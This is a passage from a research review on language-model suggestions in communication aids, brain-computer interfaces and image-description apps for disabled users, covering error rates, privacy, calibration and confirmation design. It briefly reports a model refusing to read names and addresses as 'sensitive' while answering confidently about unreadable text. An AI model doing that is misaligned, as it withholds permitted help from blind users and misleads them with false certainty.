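| I can't eat nuts | I can eat nuts | Yes, but not in SpeakFaster | Only if the user enters "can't" |
| Call Maud | Call Mom | No, both are "cm" | Yes |
| Fifteen milligrams | Fifty milligrams | Only if the user types digits | Yes |

Typing initials protects the small words that carry tense, time and negation, while typing keywords protects names and other content words. SpeakFaster allows users to protect both by spelling out one word among the initials. For example, a user could type "c Maud" to specify the name with a few more letters.

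Shen and colleagues estimate that KWickChat could save about 71 percent of keystrokes. That figure is hard to compare with SpeakFaster's because they count a suggestion as a match even when its word error rate is as high as 65 percent. They suggest that a user who wanted to say "I want to eat a burger" might accept "Can I eat a burger", which has a word error rate of 50 percent and turns a statement into a question. In a separate test, two judges gave the best of four suggestions a median score of 4 out of 5 for keeping the meaning.

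No AAC users tried KWickChat, because Shen and colleagues thought it wrong to burden people who depend on their aids with an unproven prototype. They also acknowledge a risk that the system "puts words into people's mouths".

### What the aid may hear and see

Giving a model the conversation so far roughly doubles what it can recover from initials. In daily life, however, the aid needs a microphone to follow what the partner says, and the microphone will also pick up anyone else in the room.

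Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, tested how much a camera might help a model interpret abbreviated messages. They gave Gemini 3 Pro mostly first-letter abbreviations of people's opening remarks about photographs. When the model also had a list of the objects in the picture, one of its five suggestions had the right meaning 73 percent of the time, about twice as often as with the abbreviation alone. In a second test, with AI-generated scenes and remarks, the full context raised the figure to 88 percent, again about twice the rate with the abbreviation alone.

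These gains are probably larger than a user would see. The remarks were designed to be about the scene, but someone at a meal may want to talk about their brother. In the generated test, the model also received the speaker's emotion and purpose from the same labels used to create the remark. A real aid would have to guess them or ask. Another language model judged whether the meaning matched, and no users took part.

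The evidence for using location is weaker. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which context-aware sentence prediction could in theory save 50 to 96 percent of keystrokes, depending on the assumptions. Weinberg's diary shows why an aid might save far fewer. On one night at a bar, he discussed the chords he was playing with one person, asked another about their father's health and had a philosophical debate with a third. Knowing that he was in a bar would not have helped the model much in predicting his next sentence.

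Newer devices can collect much more data. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey, describes SocialMind, a smart-glasses system that suggests what to say in everyday conversation. It uses the conversation's audio, the partner's nonverbal cues and profiles linked to people's identities. A communication aid could work the same way, although SocialMind is not one. The aid would then keep a profile of the conversation partner, who probably would not have agreed to it. Frisch and colleagues leave open whether AAC users or the people around them would want such monitoring.

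Much of this context is available without sensors. *Your voice is your voice* (Xu, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes Speak Ease, a GPT-4o system that takes the conversation partner and the emotional tone as inputs. The evaluation relied on speech and language pathologists, so it can't show how much effort this would take for users. But Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people preferred to choose a synthetic voice's expression themselves rather than let software infer it from their faces. A familiar partner can also suggest words for the user to pick from, an approach Frisch and colleagues mention. The partner then knows exactly what they are contributing.

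### Which personal facts the model may use

Grounding means tying a model's output to a particular source. In a communication aid, the source could be a list of facts that the user has approved, such as relatives' names, allergies and favorite teams. The model could then write a relative's name, such as "Maud", without guessing, and software could block any name or number that isn't in the list or the user's input.

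Retrieval finds the source material as the user writes. If the user types "can't come Friday", the software finds the most similar past messages and gives them to the model, which uses them to write a suggestion. *SocializeChat* similarly draws on the user's memories of events, routines and relationships, and takes into account how close the user is to the conversation partner.

Both methods should reduce invented facts, but neither prevents the aid from suggesting true facts that the user doesn't want to share. Suppose a man has approved "I have epilepsy" so that he can tell paramedics quickly. He types "tired today" to a new colleague, and the aid proposes "I'm tired today because of my epilepsy medication." Even if that is the reason, he had not planned to share it at work. Retrieval has the same weakness because it matches messages by topic, regardless of who they were for. If he types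 "can't come Friday" to his manager, the closest match may be a message to his sister about seeing a psychiatrist, and the aid may suggest the same explanation.

Weinberg and colleagues describe this problem using contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that suit the setting in which someone shared it. By that standard, a user who approves a fact also has to decide who may hear it and judge how long it will stay true. A persona that still mentions a dog after the dog has died could be worse than no persona.

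Labeling facts this way takes work. Weinberg tried to sort his messages by conversation as he went, but it distracted him from the people he was talking to, so he ended up grouping them by day. A simpler rule would let the model use a personal fact only after the user has started to enter it. The man with epilepsy would have to type "ep" before "epilepsy" could appear.

Even that rule would not have prevented every problem in Weinberg's diary. He once began to tell his family history, and after a couple of words the model filled in accurate details that he had mentioned only once or twice in seven months. He was impressed, but it felt invasive. The rule would have allowed those details because he had raised the subject himself.

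Retrieval has advantages over training a model on the user's messages, as Weinberg and colleagues did. With retrieval, the aid can show which old message a suggestion came from, and the user can delete that message or block its use with certain partners. Once a model has been trained on thousands of messages, nobody can easily remove one of them. To train their model, Weinberg and colleagues also had to upload the user's messages to OpenAI's servers.

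### When to offer nothing, and when to ask

Sometimes it is best for an aid to suggest nothing. When Weinberg was late for a flight, he typed 134 words at the airport in a little over two hours and rejected all 130 suggestions. While helping a friend debug code, he rejected 738 and accepted two, which contributed five words in total. An aid could stop offering suggestions for a while after a run of rejections. Frisch and colleagues similarly propose giving the language model less influence when the user is making a lot of corrections.

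Whether the aid should speak a guess without checking depends on the stakes. If a wrong message does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the guess has to be more than 90 percent likely to be right, by the same arithmetic that Kalai and colleagues apply to tests. This probability is hard to know because a model's stated confidence can be far too high, as Gorenshtein and colleagues found. Even their best rule for holding back let altered messages through.

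Asking the user is safer than guessing, but each question requires an action, so the aid should ask only about what it can't settle. It can find these points by comparing the model's attempts at a sentence. If half of them end in "bedroom" and half in "backyard", the aid could ask for the second letter of the last word, which takes one keypress and is less work than reading five sentences. Agreement among the attempts is only weak evidence that they are right, because a model with a strong bias toward "call Mom" could write it 128 times out of 128, even if the user meant something else.

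### Matching the model's freedom to the stakes

Frisch and colleagues suggest that an aid could have different modes, such as a casual one for friends, a formal one for job interviews and one for doctors that puts accuracy first. They have not yet tested these modes with AAC users. The table applies the same idea to four situations. The limits it proposes are based on reasoning and have not been tested.

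| Situation and input | What the model may do | What has to come from the user | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banter: the user selects a friend's remark to joke about | Write the whole joke | The choice to joke, and any private fact | A late joke is worthless, and a bad one rarely does lasting harm |
| Ordering food: "soup no cream" | Add grammar and politeness: "Could I have the soup without cream, please?" | Every item, quantity and "no" | The waiter acts at once. A wrong dish can go back, but an allergic reaction is dangerous |
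| Medical appointment: "tpiwan" | Offer sentences that match every initial, and fix spelling | Symptoms, times, doses and negations, with a check before the aid speaks | The doctor may change a treatment or write the error in the notes |
| Consent to an operation: "yes" | Nothing | Every word | The doctor is judging what the patient understands, and added words would be false evidence |

Under a strict setting for consent, the doctor can limit how much the patient has to type by asking short questions that test understanding, such as which leg the operation is on, and accepting answers of a word or two. The extra work then falls on the doctor, who can speak quickly.

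Switching between settings is the difficult part. A hospital visit can include ten minutes of joking with a nurse, followed by a question about allergies. If the aid chose its setting by location, it would be too strict for the jokes. If the user had to switch it, they might forget to switch back. The aid could also switch to the strict setting whenever a message mentions a medicine or an allergy, but it would miss some of these messages. It would be safer to start from the stricter setting and let the user loosen it.

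The user should be able to loosen the limits on what the model may add in most situations, including risky ones. Someone in severe pain may prefer a rough sentence now to an exact one in two minutes, and people differ in how they weigh speed against accuracy. Patients who can speak can be vague with a doctor without being made to rephrase. The user should not be able to loosen the limits when someone else has to rely on the wording, as a surgeon does with consent.

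A real choice also requires controls that the user understands. Moulam (2026), who uses AAC herself, warns in *Techno-ethics, AI and AAC* that a user could change a simple on/off button by accident or misunderstand it, and that ticking a box to confirm one's age is not enough. She also worries that a supplier could replace a model built for AAC users with a mainstream one without users choosing the change, and that people might then have to spell out words that the old model had predicted. She wants an audit trail that explains such changes.

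### Proposals for a code of practice

Individual companies currently make these decisions, for the most part. Griffiths, Slaughter and Waller (2024), in *Use of artificial intelligence (AI) in augmentative and alternative communication (AAC)*, asked members of the AAC community at a British conference whether the field needed a code of practice. The group saw many possible benefits, but also raised the risk of bias in language models and the need to ensure that users author the messages their aids speak. Participants broadly supported a code but had questions about its design and content.

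This one conference session shows that concern about authorship came from within the AAC community, but it can't establish what AAC users in general want, especially those who can't travel or who find group discussions too fast. Guidance was still being developed two years later. The August 2026 conference booklet from Communication Matters (2026), a British AAC charity, lists a talk on building responsible AI guidance for professionals who provide AAC services.

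A code would be most useful if an outsider could check whether a product follows it. A rule such as "The aid never adds a number, a name or a negation that the user did not enter or approve" is much easier to test than "The user must remain in control", because a tester can enter a few hundred messages and count the violations. The code could also require suppliers to state which sensors the aid uses, where it stores messages, and whether it still works with suggestions turned off. The last point matters to anyone whose aid depends on a company's servers. On a camping trip without a phone signal, Weinberg had to turn his suggestions off, but he could still type.

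## Making a suggestion quick to check and easy to take back

Some wrong suggestions will get through however tightly a designer limits the model. The user needs an easy way to spot them and a quick way to withdraw one that the aid has already spoken. Hospital staff had a routine for this kind of checking long before language models existed.

### A nurse with a picture board

Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center's *Communication boards for nonverbal or nonspeaking patients* (2025) describes a routine for patients who cannot point. The nurse and patient agree on one gesture for "yes" and another for "no" or "mistake". The nurse asks a few basic questions about who the patient is to check that the answers are reliable. The nurse then points to each row of the board in turn, and to each item in the row the patient picks, and says the choice aloud: "You said you need suction. Is that right?"

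In the last step, the patient only has to nod. This works partly because the message is so short. If a model had turned "suction" into "I need suction because the new tube hurts", the patient might be nodding only to the suction, so an aid that copies this routine should have the patient confirm one detail at a time. The boards also have squares for "Not on this board" and "I will spell", so patients don't have to settle for the nearest option, and a list of suggestions needs similar options.

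A person may say yes to a suggested message even when it is wrong. Mao (2025) reports in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* that one man with aphasia would give up after repeated failed attempts, or agree with people even when they had not understood him. Offering a choice between two versions ("Is it worse at night, or was it worse last night?") is probably safer than asking a question that is easiest to answer with yes.

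### Hearing the message before the partner does

An audio preview helps someone who understands speech but reads slowly or not at all. It should play through an earpiece, because a partner who overhears a draft may take it for the message. For people who can read, text on a screen serves the same purpose. T15, the man with the implanted speech BCI, sees the words on his screen first, and Card and colleagues made the synthetic voice optional at the end of the sentence.

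However, listening is a poor way to find small errors. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024), 48 people recorded sentences and listened once as a synthetic voice read back the speech recognizer's version. They then said whether it contained a mistake, and where. They located 62 percent of the places where the recognizer had left a word out, but only 2 percent of the words it had added. Overall, they located 49 percent of errors, although at least 86 percent of participants considered errors easy to identify in every version of the test.

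This weakens the case for audio previews, because language models often add words. Their additions are often whole phrases, which should be easier to hear than a single extra "really", but the experiment did not test that. Practice with synthetic speech may not help much. Nowrin and Vertanen cite an earlier study in which blind people, who have long experience of it, identified 42 percent of errors, and sighted people identified 38 percent.

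Slowing the voice only for low-confidence results looked promising. When the voice dropped from 200 to 140 words a minute for those results, people judged correctly whether there was an error 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent at normal speed and 76 percent when the voice was always slow. Only the difference between 85 and 76 percent was statistically reliable. The change of pace may have warned listeners of a possible error. It added 7 percent to the total time, while slowing every result added 20 percent. The participants were sighted native speakers. People with aphasia may need to hear a message more than once, and those in Mao's study asked for slow speech that they could replay.

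### Pictures that show the meaning

Mao's study at the University of Maryland involved eleven people with aphasia. Seven gave interviews and eight tried four prototypes over two one-hour video calls, with four people doing both.

One prototype used pictures to check important words. The user spoke or typed a note, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew it, and the user said whether the picture was right. If it was wrong, the prototype offered three other words or phrases, each with its own picture. The pictures make a suggestion easier to understand, especially for people who have trouble with both print and speech.

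The pictures worked best when a woman said "Sunday" and got a picture of an ice cream sundae. Reading the word aloud would not have revealed the error, because "Sunday" and "sundae" sound the same. She said of the extra checks, "Many steps is tiring, but necessary. Without it, will be worse." Another woman asked for "chocolate and a soup", but the software changed "and" to "in". She saw a picture of a chocolate drink, which exposed the mistake.

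But the picture can be wrong when the words are right. A note about Sunday brunch at a restaurant produced a picture of a picnic in a meadow, and "soup" produced a book labeled "noun". Such false alarms waste the user's time and make real errors easier to dismiss. A "no" can also be ambiguous. A woman who wanted a veggie sandwich rejected a picture of an ordinary one, and the prototype responded with a sandwich, a wrap and a burger. She needed a way to say that the picture was right but not specific enough.

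Pictures also help little with many of the details that matter most. One woman told Mao how guilty she felt after saying Monday when she meant Wednesday, and a drawing of two friends meeting looks the same on either day. Negation and tense are just as hard to draw. The participants preferred to use the pictures to find words and to show a partner what they meant. They thought this could work with one person but not at a family gathering, where the conversation would move on.

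The researchers operated all four prototypes while the participants spoke or typed. Mao acknowledges that this may have made the feedback too favorable. The study also doesn't show how tiring the checks would be for someone working the controls alone.

### Several candidates

In another of Mao's prototypes, the user chose whether to make a request, ask a question or state a fact, and then entered two to four keywords. GPT-3.5 wrote three sentences, which the user could hear before picking one. Six participants highly valued being able to choose the purpose. This choice would also help with the earlier example of the child who selects "dog" and "park", because one press would show whether the child wants to go to the park or is commenting on a dog there.

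Offering several candidate sentences makes repair easier only if they reflect different guesses about what the user means. One woman wanted to ask a colleague about buying a ticket and entered "employee, date, theater". The suggestions included "Is the employee scheduled to work at the theater today?" Her keywords did not include "ticket", so more sentences based on the same guess would not have helped. Three sentences that differ only in politeness also make the user read the same meaning three times. Although the model was instructed to stay within ten words, several participants still found its sentences too complex.

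R-SPEAK, a British prototype app, corrects phrases that the user speaks. Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication*, planned it with three stroke survivors and a carer. The features the group considered essential included showing the corrected phrase for review, reading it aloud and providing a button to flag wrong output. Four other people with aphasia then answered eight questions about booking a holiday, and the app showed the model's version of each answer on the screen. They gave the prototype an average of 75 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where scores above 70 count as acceptable.

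They also found it slow and sometimes inaccurate, and one participant pointed out that some people can't read the result. Users and clinicians suggested spoken output, pictures in place of text, a choice of two versions, and the ability to edit or record again. A speech therapist was more doubtful about the whole approach, saying "You need to be able to self-monitor the output". People whose aphasia prevents them from noticing their own wrong words may not notice wrong words from the model either.

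To make the app faster, the team compared smaller models on 30 recorded exchanges. The best one answered in 0.60 seconds instead of 2.42 and scored almost as well for quality (0.814 against 0.838). Another language model produced the scores by comparing the outputs with interpretations chosen by experts, who could not ask the speakers what they meant. Saving two seconds is useful in conversation, but it reduces the total time only slightly if the user needs 20 seconds to read the sentence.

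Al-Tamimi and colleagues also discuss Aphasia-GPT, which turns impaired language into clearer sentences. It has had a pilot evaluation but did not take speech as input. The evidence for R-SPEAK and Mao's prototypes is mainly about whether people liked and trusted the tools. Neither study measured how often users accepted a wrong sentence.

### Accepting part of a suggestion

Partial acceptance saves effort by letting the user keep the correct part of a suggestion. If the aid proposes "Ask Dad to come for lunch", the user can keep "Ask Dad to come" and enter only "after lunch". Weinberg's app let users do this by touch. For a switch user, the aid could highlight each word in turn until the user presses the switch at the last correct one, but this version is only a proposal.

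Deleting whole words helps in a similar way. *ChatBCI* (2024) describes a BCI speller with ten GPT-3.5 candidates and a key that deletes the last word in one action. Peracha and colleagues report that T15 used word-level fixes in 91.2 percent of the sentences he corrected.

Accepting words one at a time requires a selection for each word, which could cancel the benefit for someone who scans. It can also make errors in the overall meaning harder to notice, as when someone who meant "I can't eat nuts" accepts "I can eat nuts" because each word looks fine on its own.

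### Marking what the model added

When a user types, the aid has a record of exactly which words they entered, so it can mark the words the model added without estimating anything. If "tired today" becomes "I'm tired today because of my epilepsy medication", the last five words would stand out, which shows a slow reader where to look first. But with keyword input, the model supplies most of the small words, and marking them all would highlight most of the sentence. It would be better to mark only new facts, names, numbers and negations, and to show any word the model dropped with a line through it.

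In *From Neurons to Conversation*, a review of speech BCIs, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that interfaces separate content that brain signals support from content that a model inferred. This proposal is also untested.

Mao tested a related idea, marking errors in the user's own sentence. Misspelled words appeared in yellow, incomplete words in orange and words that did not fit the context in pink, with three suggested replacements for each. When a man wrote "Balti" for Baltimore, the prototype suggested Lahore, Gilgit and Karachi. A woman wrote "Michelle thnk you the diner last niht" to thank a friend for treating her to dinner. The prototype suggested other words for a place to eat, and the final sentence was "Michelle thank you at the diner last night." It left out that Michelle had treated her, an omission that color-coding existing words can't mark.

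Speech input creates another gap, because the recognizer may change what a person said before the marking starts. One woman was delighted that the recognizer fixed her mistakes automatically. But in Mao's fourth prototype, which helped people prepare stories to tell, the recognizer transcribed a man's "I go to London for to eat" as "for Eid", and the summary then described him as celebrating Eid in London.

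### Where a confidence figure comes from

An aid can also mark the words that are most likely to be wrong. A recognizer or language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the usual confidence figure is the probability of the chosen word. For a whole sentence, the software can multiply these figures, so ten words at 98 percent each give about 82 percent. The result applies to the exact wording rather than the meaning. "I'd like tea" and "Could I have tea" share the available probability, so both can get low figures even though the user would be happy with either.

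Raw confidence scores also tend to be high. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (2025) compares five ways of marking uncertain words in captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing students, using a cut-off of 0.995.

To check whether the confidence figures are reliable, a tester groups past suggestions by confidence level and counts how many in each group were right. The table shows an invented example with 100 suggestions.

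| Stated confidence | Suggestions | Right | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 | 48 | 80 percent | 15 points |
| 70 percent | 30 | 18 | 60 percent | 10 points |
| 40 percent | 10 | 4 | 40 percent | 0 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of suggestions in each group: (60 × 15 + 30 × 10 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 12 percentage points. A perfect score is zero. An aid that gave every suggestion here a confidence of 70 percent would score zero, because 70 of the 100 are right, but the user would learn nothing about which ones to check.

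Suppose the aid flags every suggestion with a confidence below 90 percent. It flags 40 suggestions, including 18 of the 30 wrong ones, and leaves 60 unflagged, 12 of them wrong. A user who reads everything with equal care and catches 80 percent of errors would miss 6. With flags, the same user might catch 95 percent of the flagged errors but relax over the rest and catch only 25 percent of those, missing about 10 in all. The flags reduce missed errors only if the user still catches more than about 58 percent of the unflagged ones. The display encourages the user to relax because it shows a confidence of 95 percent for the unflagged suggestions, which implies 3 errors among them instead of the actual 12.

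### What happened when people used the marks

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested marking low-confidence words in transcripts of ordinary speech. They first examined nine speech recognizers, using the cut-off that worked best for each transcript. Depending on the recognizer, on average 41 to 55 percent of the marked words were wrong, and 36 to 64 percent of the errors were marked. These figures exclude words that the recognizer dropped, which have no confidence score.

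They then asked 36 people to correct German transcripts while the recording played once. The participants removed 47 percent of the errors when no words were marked, 48 percent when about 4 percent of words were marked, and 45 percent when 13 to 21 percent were marked. The differences were not statistically significant. With the sparser marks, people were clearly more likely to fix marked errors, but they did not fix more errors overall. The marks seem to have shifted their attention without increasing it. Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier research in which marks also drew people toward some errors and away from others.

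The participants had no reading or writing impairments, and they were comparing someone else's words with a recording under time pressure. A person checking their own message knows what they meant and may have more time. But Kuhn and colleagues also note that confidence scores tend to become less reliable as recognition gets worse, so the marks would be least trustworthy for people with severe dysarthria, whose transcripts contain the most errors.

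### Why context can make an error look certain

In brain-to-text systems such as T15's, a language model uses context to choose among the guesses of a neural decoder, the network that reads the brain signals. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text*, a study from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested the effect of the decoder's calibration by changing only the probabilities assigned to its guesses while keeping its top guess the same. Better calibration substantially improved the whole system's performance.

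The likely reason is that context can rarely recover the right word when the decoder puts 99 percent on a wrong one, but the language model has a better chance of correcting the error when the split is 55 to 40. The researchers adjusted the probabilities artificially, so their result shows how much good calibration would help but not how to achieve it.

*Probabilistic Co-Control in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a preprint from April 2026, traces the overconfidence to a common way of training decoders, in which the network must learn both which sounds occurred and when. Extreme probabilities help it determine the timing. Training the network in two stages, with the timing worked out separately, made the probabilities more reliable without reducing the decoder's accuracy.

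Context can improve accuracy, but it can also cause problems. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, studied software that matches three seconds of brain activity to the right clip of speech. On English recordings, with 1,464 clips to choose from, adding context raised accuracy from 44 to 59 percent. They measured confidence as the gap between the two highest scores. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the larger gap 87 percent of the time.

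Among the answers that were wrong before the software used context, the results were more mixed. When the right clip had started in second or third place, the answers that context corrected usually had a larger gap than those it left wrong, but when it had started between 21st and 50th place, the reverse was usually true. A right answer that starts far behind has to catch up, so it tends to win narrowly, while one wrong answer can finish far ahead of another. Almost half of the remaining errors came from cases where the right clip had started below 20th place.

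Zhang and Liu propose keeping the evidence from the brain signal separate from the evidence from the context. With both available, their software could offer a short list of candidates in 74.5 percent of cases instead of 56.7 percent, and 92 percent of the lists still contained the right candidate. They tested this on existing recordings, not with people trying to communicate.

The same idea would help the woman who says "call Maud". Her speech pointed clearly to Maud and the context to Mom. If an aid kept a separate figure for each source, rather than only the combined one, it could detect the disagreement and prompt her with "Mom or Maud?"

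### Taking a message back

Deleting a message after the aid has spoken it does not make the partner forget it. In the earlier example, the patient's two contradictory messages left the nurse 80 percent sure that the patient was comfortable. If a single button made the aid say, "That's not what I meant. Please wait," the nurse could discard the wrong message and judge by "I don't feel good" alone. The nurse's estimate would then fall to about 31 percent.

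The user can also press the button to ask the partner for time. A woman in Mao's study said of people who turn to her husband for answers, "They just need to wait for me to finish." Another suggested opening with "Hi! I had a stroke. Can you be slower?" so that a bus driver wouldn't think she was drunk. Either kind of phrase takes one selection if the aid has it ready.

Rejecting an output can also improve the system. *X2T* (2022) describes a typing interface that treats each backspace as a sign that its last output was wrong and adjusts itself. With gaze input, it did better than a fixed interface in under half an hour. The backspace needs a signal that works independently of the typing input, such as a button or a sip-and-puff switch. Retracting a message also needs a separate signal, because an aid that keeps misreading a user's only signal could misread the retraction too. An aid that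 learns from retractions would also have to allow for people who retract a message because they have changed their minds.

For speech BCIs, Khajehnejad and colleagues recommend making rollback quick, showing which words the system has revised, and leaving uncertain words open to change until there is enough evidence for them. The partner may still miss a change, so one option is to keep the withdrawn sentence on the screen, crossed out, with its replacement underneath. The aid should also remove the withdrawn sentence from the conversation history it gives the model, or the next suggestion may build on the mistake.

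### When a confirmation is worth the delay

All these checks slow down people who already communicate slowly. At 4 seconds each, 100 confirmations a day take almost seven minutes. The delays also come during conversations, where even a three-second pause is awkward. T15 takes about 12 seconds to say an 11-word sentence, so a 4-second confirmation would add a third to that time.

A confirmation saves time overall if it takes less time than the product of three quantities: the chance that the message is wrong, the share of wrong messages the confirmation would catch, and the time lost when a wrong message is spoken. The figures in the table are illustrative.

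| Confirmation | Time it takes | Chance the message is wrong | Errors it catches | Worth it if a spoken error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the whole message | 4 seconds | 10 percent | 50 percent | 80 seconds |
| Answering a question about one risky detail | 4 seconds | 10 percent | 80 percent | 50 seconds |
| The same question, with a more accurate model | 4 seconds | 2 percent | 80 percent | 250 seconds |
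| The same question, for a slow switch user | 12 seconds | 10 percent | 80 percent | 150 seconds |

Rereading catches a smaller share of errors than a question about a single detail because the user has already read the message once and missed the error. The question presents the message differently, as the nurse does by saying the choice aloud.

By this measure, a remark about a film needs no confirmation, because clearing up a mistake would take perhaps 20 seconds. The harm from a wrong dose could far exceed any figure in the table, so the slow switch user should confirm it too. A good retraction button makes many confirmations unnecessary because it limits the consequences of a spoken error. It helps much less when the partner acts on the message at once or writes it down.

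Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation when the system's confidence is low or the consequences are serious. The seriousness of the consequences is the better trigger, because high stated confidence often accompanied changed meanings in Gorenshtein and colleagues' tests. Asking for confirmation of every message may make the check ineffective, since someone who has already approved fifty correct messages that day will probably approve the next one without reading it, even if it contains the wrong dose.

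## Descriptions and captions of what the user cannot see or hear

A person who writes with a communication aid usually knows what they mean and can compare a suggestion with it. A blind person who photographs a letter has nothing to compare the description with, because they can't see the letter. A deaf person reading captions has the same problem with speech. Both can judge whether the text is plausible, but a wrong date is usually as plausible as the right one.

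The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026), a survey of 1,735 American adults, describes a person who asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of skin medication. The tool answered "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." The user caught the error because a tube of cream holds no tablets. If the tool had instead changed "twice a day" to "four times a day", the user would have had no reason to doubt it.

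### How blind people check a description

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews in autumn 2023 with 26 Americans, all but one of them blind, who regularly used apps that describe what a phone's camera captures. Only seven used an app built on a large language model at the time, so many of the errors the participants describe come from older software, but their ways of checking would work with any app.

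| Check | Example | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touch or sound | An app suggested an ice pop, but the wrapping felt like a pack of corn on the cob | A few seconds | Print, and packages with the same shape |
| Another photo | Turning a round pill bottle to get the rest of the label | Repeated attempts, often without knowing what was wrong with the last one | Mistakes the model makes even with a good photo |
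| A second app | One app reported a clock and another a hat | Time to hear both, with no way to choose between them | Mistakes that both apps make |
| Prior knowledge | A regular at a bar heard the names of brands it doesn't sell | Almost nothing | Anything new to the user |
| A sighted person | Asking a driver the color of a shirt | Waiting, and some privacy | Details the user doesn't think to ask about |

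Blind people cannot always catch an object recognizer's errors by touch. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which blind people used a recognizer on canned food, soda and bags of chips. They found only half of its errors, even after several attempts, possibly because the packages were so similar in shape and size.

When a description is wrong, the user can't easily tell whether the photo was bad, in which case taking another makes sense, or the model made a mistake. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that people often blamed their own aim or lighting for minor errors instead of questioning the model. The apps gave limited help with aiming. One that Alharbi and colleagues' participants used announced which edges of a page were visible, but didn't tell them which way to move the phone or how far.

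Prior knowledge helps users catch errors in a description, but it works best when they least need the description. Participants easily corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" in web addresses. But when an app read "10/01" on a form as a deadline of October 1st, the result seemed reasonable, although the correct date was January 10th. Newer tools still have this limitation. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), one participant caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject. The system had not flagged it as uncertain.

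Some people check an answer by acting on it. A school employee had Be My AI read the extension number off a work phone, then dialed it and reached the counselor instead. This is a good test when a wrong number only leads to an awkward call, but it is not a safe way to check a medication dose. Asking the same app again is a weaker check. When Be My AI called a participant's white cane a hiking pole, the participant asked which of the two it was, and the app repeated its mistake.

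### Two weeks of photos and questions

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured how often a more recent model was wrong in daily life. Between October and December 2024, 13 blind people and 7 with low vision each used a camera app for two weeks. GPT-4o wrote a one-sentence description of every photo, and the user could then ask questions. The participants produced 551 diary entries.

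The researchers checked each description against its photo and scored it 3 if the photo supported everything in it, 2 if it contained one hallucination, and 1 if it contained more than one. About 92 percent scored 3. In the team's earlier study of an older captioning model, which used a somewhat different scale, 32 percent of descriptions got the top score.

The model did much worse when people asked questions. The researchers judged that the photo contained enough information to answer 549 of the 626 questions.

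| Result | All answerable questions | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete with nothing false | 346 (63 percent) | 64 (41 percent) |
| Partly or entirely false | 122 (22 percent) | 54 (35 percent) |
| The model declined to answer | 59 (11 percent) | 28 (18 percent) |
| Ignored question or technical failure | 22 (4 percent) | 10 (6 percent) |
| Total | 549 | 156 |

Excluding questions the model did not answer, 26 percent of all answers and 46 percent of answers about text contained something false. A one-sentence overview can leave out whatever is hard to read, but someone who asks about a dose needs the exact number. The errors included a wrong address, wrong cooking times and confusion between 100 and 200 milligrams.

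The model also sometimes refused to read names and addresses because it treated them as sensitive, yet it gave confident answers when the text was unreadable. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes the same weakness in more recent research: the models can't reliably distinguish knowledge from an educated guess. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models and found hallucinations among their problems.

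Participants nevertheless rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness, and chose one of the two lowest ratings in only 26 of 446 completed entries. They usually gave these low ratings after discovering an error right away, by acting on the answer or asking someone. One man asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mold on it. The app reported none, but a friend who was there saw some. Without the friend, he might have eaten the cheese and rated the answer as trustworthy.

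All 20 participants had used such apps before, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on this one alone. Newer models probably misread fewer labels than GPT-4o did in 2024, but a high trust rating for a newer model wouldn't prove that, because people can't lower their ratings for errors they don't notice.

### Who reports harm

*Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), a further analysis of the foundation's survey, compares users who can check the source with users who can't. Of the 290 blind and low-vision people who used AI descriptions, 21 percent said a mistake had hurt them or made their life harder, compared with about 9 percent of sighted users. For captions, the figures were 24 percent of deaf and hard-of-hearing users (a group of only 54 people) and 4 percent of nondisabled users.

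One likely reason for the gap is that blind and low-vision users cannot check the descriptions. About half of them also relied on descriptions every day, compared with 9 percent of sighted users, so they had many more chances to encounter a harmful error. They also used the tools more often to read text, the task in which the diary study found the most errors.

The survey can include only mistakes that people discovered. One person avoided serious errors on a tax form by reviewing the AI's answers with a human. Someone who skipped that step might have reported no harm in the survey, then learned of the errors when the tax office contacted them a year later.

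The foundation found that disabled people rated AI descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled people did, but rated captions as less accurate. It inferred that disabled people detect caption errors more easily. However, 473 of the 527 disabled caption users had full hearing and could compare the captions with the sound, so the pattern is weak evidence about deaf readers.

Hanuschock and Silverman also found that 60 percent of description users would rather have an AI tool than a person read sensitive material to them, as long as the tool didn't save or share the images. Only 17 percent of disabled users would still prefer the tool if it shared the images with a technology company. A sighted reader is probably the best check on an AI tool's reading of a bank statement or a prescription, but these are the documents that many people least want to show anyone.

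### Comparing nine descriptions of one picture

Comparing apps by hand takes time, so Chen, Iyer and Pavel built a system that does it automatically (*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, 2025).

1. The user uploads a picture and enters a question about it.
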